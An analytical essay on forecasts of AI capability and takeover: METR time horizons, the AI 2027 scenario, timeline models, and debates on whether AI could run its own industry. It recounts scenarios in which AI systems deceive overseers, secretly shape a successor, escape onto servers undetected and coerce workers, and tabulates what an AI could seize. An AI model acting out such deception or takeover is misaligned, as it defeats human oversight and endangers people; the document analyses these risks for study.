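In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, takes eight hours. Skilled professionals made timed attempts at most of the tasks, totalling more than 2,500 hours. Each AI model then tried every task about eight times.

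For each model, the researchers fitted a curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

Kwa and colleagues found that a model's 80% time horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour horizon performs as follows.

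| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The success rate an AI needs for a takeover depends on the route it takes. An AI that can attack hundreds of poorly defended servers needs to succeed only occasionally, but one that has to hide a plan for months must avoid even one serious mistake. The 50% horizon is therefore more useful for judging the first AI than the second.

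AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI works for two hours.

### What the March 2025 results showed

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, almost always succeeded at tasks that take people less than four minutes. Models of its generation succeeded less than 10% of the time at tasks that take people more than about four hours. The time horizon of AI models, a measure of how long a task they can complete, had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. The paper projected from this trend that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

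Even if every measured horizon were ten times too long, this date would be only about two years later, the time AI would need for another 3.3 doublings.

A more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can score the answers. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those that required finding information they hadn't been given, although they improved on these about as fast as on the tidier ones. Kwa and colleagues also tested models on some real repairs to METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the models' results matched the contractors' times better. A "two-hour task" may therefore take an experienced employee only 7 to 24 minutes.

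### Version 1.1 and the latest values

By January 2026 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's test set. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new set, the estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. Part of the change came from the new tasks, which lowered the time horizons estimated for old models and raised them for new ones. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates of how long people would take for the rest.

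In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). Two months later the tasks were too easy again. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours.

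METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Model | Year | 50% time horizon |
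|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 figures predate the March correction. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, AI will reach the one-month horizon around spring 2027, at least a year before the earliest date in the original forecast.

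The rate of growth is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that human time is a good overall guide to how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink at tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes. A tenfold rise in the horizon may therefore be a bigger achievement at some points on the scale than at others.

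METR's November tests also included work that a computer can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week on software is weak evidence of whether an AI could choose a research direction or judge whom to trust in a conspiracy.

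### The story told in *AI 2027*

Two weeks after METR published its trend, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described month by month how the automation of AI research might lead to an AI takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo had been a researcher at OpenAI. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains a series of AI systems mainly to speed up its own research.

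| Date in the story | System | What it can do | Speed of progress in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems quickly but is bad at even simple long tasks | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Almost matches top experts at running experiments, but not at choosing them | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Outperforms the best human coders | 4 times |
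| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Outperforms every human at AI research | 50 times |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | Far exceeds Agent-4 and can quickly learn to beat top experts in other fields | Not stated |
| Mid-2028 | Agent-5, improved | Far exceeds the best humans in every field | Not stated |

Agent-4 has goals its makers didn't intend. It handles much of OpenBrain's daily business and cybersecurity, but it doesn't try to escape, because people might notice and it expects to be asked to design its successor anyway. Staff find signs that it is working against them, and a committee of managers and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

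In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and the staff isolate the copies of Agent-4, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. So an AI that is better than any human at AI research and already runs much of a company can still be stopped if two committee members change their minds.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and the committee gives Agent-5 more and more freedom. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could plausibly have kept control. By then Agent-5 is superhuman at AI research and office politics, and it becomes a full superintelligence within about six months.

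### How much the humans hand over

Until 2030, people give the AI nearly everything it gains. Officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. American generals let it operate weapons without human approval because it tells them that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI plans the factories. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and human workers build the factories, following instructions on their phones and glasses. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month.

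The American and Chinese systems then agree on a joint successor, which persuades governments to let it expand further. It uses force only in mid-2030, when it kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then robots can do all the work it needs.

The story supports the view that superintelligence would be sufficient for a takeover if people cooperated, but it gives less reason to think superintelligence is necessary. Agent-5 could plausibly stage a coup in December 2027, but it waits because people might still manage to switch it off and it has no reason to hurry. Its ability when it finally acts therefore reflects its caution as well as the difficulty of the task. Much of its persuasion is also easy, because the committee had already decided that things were probably fine, and generals who fear a rival need little encouragement to buy weapons. A less capable AI might have obtained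 some of the same powers from the same people.

It might not have kept them, though. A less capable system would have had to deceive investigators for years without making Agent-4's mistakes, while the robots it depended on were still under construction.

Kokotajlo and colleagues set a much lower threshold for taking computing power. In their scenario, the safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, if it ever escaped and wanted to, even though its research judgement is only as good as a below-average OpenBrain scientist's. But nobody in the story knows how well it would do after the first few weeks, so this is more a claim about gaining servers than about keeping them.

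Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated 2030 for a superhuman coder.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting method at the end of 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks several milestones, including these three.

| Milestone | Definition |
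|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AI for which a leading lab would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | AI that can do all AI research by itself, so that a lab no longer needs human researchers |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Human-level AI is a lower standard than Top-Expert-Dominating AI because it only has to match one capable person. An Automated Coder could still fall well short of human-level AI, since it might be unable to run a shop.

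The model first extends METR's trend to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive. It then estimates how quickly AI will acquire "research taste", meaning skill at choosing what to study and which experiments to run, and finally how fast AI will improve itself once it does all the research. In the median case, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, so better research taste alone isn't enough to make progress accelerate. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last.

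The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. About two years of a five-year shift came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The old model had ignored diminishing returns and contained a bug. Slower expected growth in chips and staff added another year, as did the need for chips to run experiments. The forecasters changed their dates more because they had improved their model than because of events in 2025, so further large revisions are likely even without surprising news.

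The most troublesome assumption is that the time horizon will double faster and faster. The forecasters think it will because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. It is also unknown what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month at 80% success would be enough, or whether it would have to be 100 years.

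The table shows why these two questions matter. It starts from a horizon of one working week and a first doubling that takes four months.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a one-year horizon | Time to reach a 100-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 18 months | 29 months |
| The same time | 23 months | 49 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 29 months | 89 months |

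In the first row, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. A few years of data are hardly enough to distinguish the three rows, but their dates differ by up to five years.

### Grading *AI 2027* and moving the dates forward

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they predicted. Scores on a well-known coding test had risen more slowly than expected, as had their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

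In the story, AI progresses from full coding automation to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same progression would take about one and a half times as long, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so they moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Two months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's own forecasts earlier. It adopted METR's version 1.1 and added new models, whose horizons had continued the faster trend since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one.

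*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, put progress at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. It found no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects in mid-2026, as happens in the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
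| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| August 2026, 10% chance by | January 2027 | June 2027 | January 2027 |
| August 2026, 90% chance by | April 2030 | October 2070 | January 2050 |

All these dates are for an Automated Coder, and those in the first three rows are medians. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate delay by governments or labs. The same group revised its forecasts again in November 2026.

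The three forecasters almost agree on the earliest plausible date and differ by decades on the latest. Lifland leaves more room for obstacles that the model doesn't include, such as a shortage of suitable training data.

### Forecasting from uplift

The August update relied less on time horizons and more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

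months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these inputs, uplift minus 1 would grow from 1 to 19 in about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The next table changes one input at a time.

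| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The last row uses the uplift that the full AI Futures Model gives for an Automated Coder. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32 adds less than four months to the forecast, whereas raising the required time horizon from a month to 100 years would add more than three years, even if the horizon doubled every four months. The main advantage of forecasting from uplift is that the result depends less on the threshold chosen.

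Its weakness is that nobody has measured uplift well. A METR study found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In an Anthropic survey in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4. According to such surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. Kokotajlo chose a longer doubling time, partly because the latest model was unusually good for its date and partly because colleagues he respects thought progress was slower.

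People who enjoy using AI may well exaggerate how much it helps them. If they always overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the estimated starting point is wrong but the doubling time is still correct. It would be a bigger problem if employees grew more enthusiastic during those seven months, because that could distort the doubling time too.

Kokotajlo's overall median is six months earlier than the date from the simple calculation, partly because the doublings in the full model speed up as AI takes over more of the coding. The third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used five- to sevenfold a year.

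All three methods gave similar dates with Kokotajlo's estimates, and he took this as some reason for confidence. It is a weak reason, because time horizons, uplift and revenue all reflect the same few coding models, and the same person chose the inputs for each method. The forecasters admit that they might have unconsciously picked numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

### METR's simpler model

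METR's Thomas Kwa had criticised the AI Futures Model in February 2026 for being too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. Changing one of the model's 33 parameters, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier than the last, could move the arrival of an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The switch to uplift in August largely addresses this objection.

Kwa offered an alternative with eight parameters in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It consists of two equations:

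speed of software progress = (L ÷ (1 − *f*))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

*f* = σ(*v* × (log(C × S) − log E))

L is human labour, C is computing power, S is software efficiency and *f* is the share of AI research that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining share, so the same labour achieves more as *f* rises. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and computing power contribute, and β sets how quickly software gets harder to improve. In the second equation, *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute, C × S, grows. E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the work, and *v* sets how fast *f* rises.

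The middle values of Kwa's ranges give roughly the same date. At these values, AI had automated 37.5% of the research in January 2026, and effective compute must grow about two-million-fold to raise this to 99%. Software efficiency was improving fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. At that rate, AI would automate 99% of the research after 5.7 years, in autumn 2031. Kwa expects growth in chips to slow after 2029 and software to get harder to improve, but also expects automation to speed up progress. The full model's median is 2032.

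This is later than the AI Futures Project's dates for an Automated Coder, but the achievement is more demanding because it covers nearly all AI research, not only coding. Kwa also made deliberately cautious assumptions, such as that AI never automates quite everything and that people can't work around a slow task by doing more of the others. Even the hundredfold gain in labour at 99% automation has a limited effect, because α is only about 0.2 in the middle of its range, and 100^0.2 is about 2.5.

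Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. That claim is stronger than the evidence allows. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, and its inputs are educated guesses drawn partly from other forecasting models, so it is not an independent check on those models.

The model also treats coding and research taste as a single skill. If research taste improves more slowly, AI could do almost all the coding years before it does 99% of the research. METR's November results, in which models finished week-long software tasks but designed no useful tests, suggest that research taste already lags behind coding. Halstead cites preliminary contrary evidence from P-Zero Research, where Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks whose answers the testers could check.

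## January to June 2026: Whether AI could run its own power plants, mines and factories

An AI that did all the research at a leading lab would still depend on people to make its chips and supply its electricity. In January 2026, Cotra proposed a milestone for when this dependence ends, which she called self-sufficient AI. She defined it as a population of AI systems and their supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

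Cotra prefers forecasting this to forecasting AGI because it is more concrete. Most people can picture a world without humans and ask whether the power would stay on.

### What self-sufficiency involves

If AI still used today's kind of hardware, robots would have to maintain the power grid and the data centres. The AI systems could multiply for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips, but they would then need more chips. Robots would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers, and build data centres and power stations for the finished chips. Over longer periods, the AI systems would have to replace materials that ran out, cope with pollution from their own factories and prepare for geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science well beyond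 what people know.

AI that could run a power station through robots would still miss the milestone if people were doing the work, because there might be no robots on site to take over if those people died. Cotra expects no more than a couple of years between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it. AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can, and they could move into their suppliers' businesses if the suppliers were slow to automate.

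An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would soon lose its power supply. A capable planner would therefore wait, though an AI that misjudged its situation or didn't care about surviving might not. But Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control of it while people still did essential physical work. Such systems could also trick or force people into building the machines they lacked, as the AI does in *AI 2027*.

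Her forecast is that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten.

### The debate with Lee

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra that *Asterisk* magazine published in June 2026, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

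They disagree more about AI's physical abilities than about its cognitive abilities. Lee had written that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. If he is right, human-level intelligence is not sufficient for this kind of takeover, since AI could understand a mine as well as any engineer and still lack the equipment to dig.

Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on simpler robots. Six years before the debate, he watched the company Starship deliver lunches with a box on wheels that drove at four miles an hour. It seemed to work, and he wrote that such robots would soon be everywhere. The hardware needed no breakthrough and the company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Waymo's driverless cars could handle 99% of situations a decade ago, and nobody could predict how long reaching 99.99% would take. Lee thinks it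 would take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all of a person's physical abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap ones.

Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, had made a related point to Cotra in an earlier conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Some products have to fail in real use before their makers can improve them, so makers have to wait for the failures and customers have to put up with them.

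Both of Lee's examples come from public streets, where strangers get in the way. A mine owner can fence off an area for robots and tolerate a few broken robots, so progress could be faster in mines.

### Hands, touch and repair

Lee doubts that robots' hands are good enough. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. A robot can learn to dance more easily than to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, who chaired the debate, added the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record what a hand feels, so AI has little data to learn from. Others reply that different sensors might suffice, as laser scanners help driverless cars make up for cameras that see less well than eyes.

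Cotra suspects that robots are held back more by their minds than by their bodies. The best evidence for this is remote control. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that surgeons now operate through machines. If a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, its body is good enough for that work. Amputees also farm and weld with a two-fingered hook that has no sense of touch. But Binder, a researcher at the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, says remote control was worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present, which suggests that it was slower or more expensive than working by hand.

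Owners could also change the work to suit the robots, by fitting machines with bigger knobs or mounting tools directly on a robot's arm. Robots' poor hands may therefore delay self-sufficiency less than Lee's other worry, repair. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts.

The effect on numbers is large, because

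robots at work ≈ robots made per year × average working life in years

Factories making 100 million robots a year would sustain a billion working robots if each lasted ten years, but only about two million if each lasted a week. Without human help, robots would also have to do all the repairs, and their population would shrink if maintaining and replacing a robot took more work than the robot did in its lifetime.

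Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, reports that Chinese companies have moved from prototypes to industrial production of humanoid robots, and that the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough. Lee said he would change his mind if cheap, reliable humanoids spread quickly, even ones with bad hands. Cotra said she would move her forecast for robots to a later date if general-purpose robotics made no progress over the next couple of years.

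### What chip workers know

Lee asked what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. The staff learned much of what they know from experience and never wrote it down. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know details such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

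Cotra answered that companies could train AI on these jobs while the experts are still there, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. Lee wasn't sure that companies would have much reason to do the training, because replacing the staff might save wages without making a factory run much faster. Collier replied that a shortage of trained people makes it hard to build new factories in the United States. Cotra added that AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can easily supply.

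Cotra's first answer is convincing for chip factories, because there is so much money in chips. It is less convincing for a small company that makes one valve or chemical those factories need, where nobody would earn much by training an AI. She expects general-purpose robots to cover such jobs, just as language models learned to write essays and answer history questions from the same training. But an AI learning by trial and error would have to work out how to make chips before the ones it ran on wore out. An AI that understood this would have a reason to keep the experts alive until it had learned what they know.

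### The last 1% of the work

Many physical jobs are scattered across many places, such as climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable or crawling under a floor to connect one. Even if a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, a person still has to be there to do the other 1%. Lee expects companies to keep using specialised machines with people beside them, because a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and more durable than a humanoid, and a person can bring it the parts.

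Cotra expects profit to drive automation. Lee's best argument may be that an owner does not profit from replacing the last worker if the replacement costs more than the wage.

Binder thinks a few jobs that only people can do would hardly slow growth. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could do it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. This is a good argument against expecting slow growth, but an economy in which people do 5% of the work would still stop if they all died. The economy could therefore grow enormously without AI being self-sufficient. An AI that wanted independence could automate the remaining jobs at a loss, but it would first need to control a lot of money or machinery. In that case, takeover would come before self-sufficiency and help to bring it about.

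### Machines that aren't robots

Cotra thinks AI might not need robots to run its industry. Superintelligent systems could instead design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, by directing people and robots in laboratories. In her January post she imagined bacteria-like machines that could reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

Lee accepts that a clever enough AI would probably find something of the kind, but he thinks it could take decades. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, yet nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Muscles and skin might likewise have advantages that steel and plastic can't match.

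Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, a page of the supplement to their book, that a superintelligence wouldn't need its own industry at first. It could run on human computers, use existing robots to build better robot factories and order what it needed from DNA synthesis laboratories until it no longer needed people.

Bacteria show that machines can copy themselves from cheap ingredients, but not how long it would take to design new ones that also do useful work. The tiny machines in these scenarios come from a superintelligence, so they aren't evidence that a weaker AI could do without people.

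### Weaker milestones

Cotra suggested an easier milestone, in which a thousand unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI tells them. Lee agreed that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, if people were willing, which he hoped they wouldn't be. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because the jobs are so scattered. Cotra said she was also imagining millions of robots, with people filling the gaps, but Lee still thought thousands of people would be too few.

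*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) also considers AI-directed human labour. The researcher David Manheim objected that the paper might greatly underestimate the benefits, because it assumes that workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If the best workers are many times better than the average, an AI that could bring everyone up to their standard would gain much more. The gain would depend on the job, since instructions through an earpiece can tell a novice electrician which wire to cut but can't give a novice welder a steady hand.

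In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defined three stages for any sector of the economy.

| Stage | What would happen if people stopped working in the sector |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines would just barely keep producing something by themselves |
| Parity | Output would fall by less than it would if the AI were removed instead |
| Supremacy | Output would rise, because people only get in the way |

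Chess has reached supremacy, but farming has not reached adequacy. Tractors and harvesters have made farms much more productive, but none of them would run without people.

Cotra thinks AI research might already be close to adequacy and expects it to get there within a couple of years. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year. She then expects AI to learn physical jobs from far less data than it needs today and to spread through AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. To be self-sufficient, AI needs roughly adequacy in AI production. Cotra thinks that by the time AI production reached supremacy, every country would rely on an automated army and AI could take over easily.

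It would be hard to notice when AI first became able to do this work without people. No company would hand its research to machines that could only just manage it, so nobody would run the test. The same is true of power grids, where the test would mean running the grid without any staff.

### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose the world makes 10,000 useful humanoid robots a year and self-sufficiency requires an output of 100 million a year. That is a 10,000-fold increase, or about 13.3 doublings. It would take a little over 13 years if output doubled every year, or less than seven if it doubled every six months.

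Both rates have some support. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months since 2022. They warn that growing quickly from a few hundred robots is easy, and that most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

Output is now higher. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and projects more than 50,000 for the year. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) puts the total at more than 38,000 by the end of September. Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, quotes the head of a Chinese industry body who counted more than 40,000 from China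 alone in the first half. The two first-half counts are less than one doubling apart, so using one rather than the other moves the arrival date by less than a year at either rate.

Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of the year were for entertainment, research or data collection. Factories took 13% and warehouses 5%. If those two shares hold all year, about 9,000 of the 50,000 will go to industrial work, so 10,000 is a fair starting point for useful humanoids and 50,000 for humanoids of any kind. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that most of the growth between July and September came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

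The next table adds two slower rates. The market research company IDC (2026) forecasts output of about 510,000 humanoids in 2030, which implies doubling every 14 months from 50,000 in 2026. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) found that installations of ordinary industrial robots rose 11% in 2025, to more than 600,000. At that rate, installations would double every 6.6 years.

| Output doubles every | 10,000 to 100 million | 50,000 to 100 million | 50,000 to 1 million |
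|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.6 years | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 12 months | 13.3 years | 11 years | 4.3 years |
| 14 months | 15.5 years | 12.8 years | 5 years |
| 6.6 years | 88 years | 72 years | 29 years |

If the number of robots starts at 10,000 at the end of 2026 and doubles every six months, it will reach 100 million in 2033, well within Cotra's ten years. If it doubles every year, it will get there in 2040. Both dates are before 2046, the earliest that Lee finds plausible. His forecast therefore requires growth to slow a lot or robots to remain unable to do the work, however many there are, and he expects some of both.

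Doubling every six months means growing fourfold every year. Denain and Rivière found that American tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year during the Second World War and fighter production 2.8-fold. Humanoid makers would have to sustain fourfold growth for longer than the United States was in the war. They would also run short of reducers, the precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current supplies would limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, and robots with better hands need many more reducers.

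Suppliers can expand, and a new factory takes only six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint. Denain and Rivière considered a scenario in which demand surges at the end of 2027 because robots can do most manual work. They thought robot output could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Cotra thinks AI would need millions of robot bodies rather than hundreds of millions. If she is right, there could be enough durable robots in the early 2030s, provided they were also capable enough.

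### The industrial explosion

Those estimates assume that people run the factories. If robots could build robots and everything else that robots need, industry could grow without more human workers. Davidson and Hadshar call this an industrial explosion. Their estimate of its speed is similar to Binder's in the technical series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, in which a fully automated economy doubles in about a year.

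Binder used US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. He assumed that robots and computers replaced every worker, and calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if they reinvested everything they made. With factories running at an emergency pace, the continuous growth rate was 0.788 a year, which gives a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ 0.788 years, or about ten and a half months.

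Robots themselves would hardly slow this down. One that costs $30,000 and replaces $30 an hour of labour around the clock pays for itself in six weeks. The economy would take much longer than that to double because industry would also have to double the factories, steel and power stations that robots need. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but Binder still puts it well under two years. It would be closer to two if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

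One reader of the series thought advanced chips would be the bottleneck, because chip-making is complicated and new factories take a long time to build. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the machinery an economy needs, so the economy could afford to build far more chip factories. The reader answered that more money might not speed up such a complex industry, and that the bottleneck might appear only after several doublings. Lee's point about tacit knowledge supports the reader, at least until AI has learned what the chip workers know.

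The explosion would also start slowly, because today's economy is mostly set up to serve consumers. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more to double again. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

Binder's calculation starts when AI can do any job a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. That is close to human-level AI, so the calculation estimates how quickly such AI could acquire bodies, but not whether a weaker AI could run an industry.

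### What AI could hold while people do the work

Most takeovers don't require robots, because people already do the work that keeps the resource useful.

| What the AI takes | Who would do the physical work | Whether it needs physical autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Money or servers | Bank and data-centre staff, who may not know | No |
| A large share of an economy | Employees of companies the AI controls | No |
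| A state | Officials, police and soldiers who follow orders | No, but they could refuse |
| The whole world, with people alive | Many millions of workers | Not at first, but they could strike or sabotage it |
| The world after everyone has died | Robots or other machines | Yes |

Human rulers also rely on other people to generate their electricity. They stay in power because enough people obey them out of loyalty, fear or the need for a wage. An AI could use the same motives, or deceive people about whom they were working for, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

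But people can fight back against an AI that depends on them. An AI that ruled through threats would have to guard against every technician who could cut off its power, so it would need either very good surveillance or workers who couldn't organise. It might therefore control a state only briefly, which would not count as a takeover.

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. An AI could hardly recruit or coerce that many without being noticed. If automation cut the number to a few thousand, willing helpers or hostages might be enough, long before every job was automated. Cotra wants researchers to work out the current number and track how fast it falls.

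## July to October 2026: What AI systems have taken without permission

An AI doesn't need robots to steal money or server time, so this is probably the first kind of takeover that could happen. Researchers were testing for it well before any serious case became known. In 2024 METR analysed how an AI might copy itself onto other computers and earn enough to pay for them. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills an AI would need to do this.

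### Tests of self-replication

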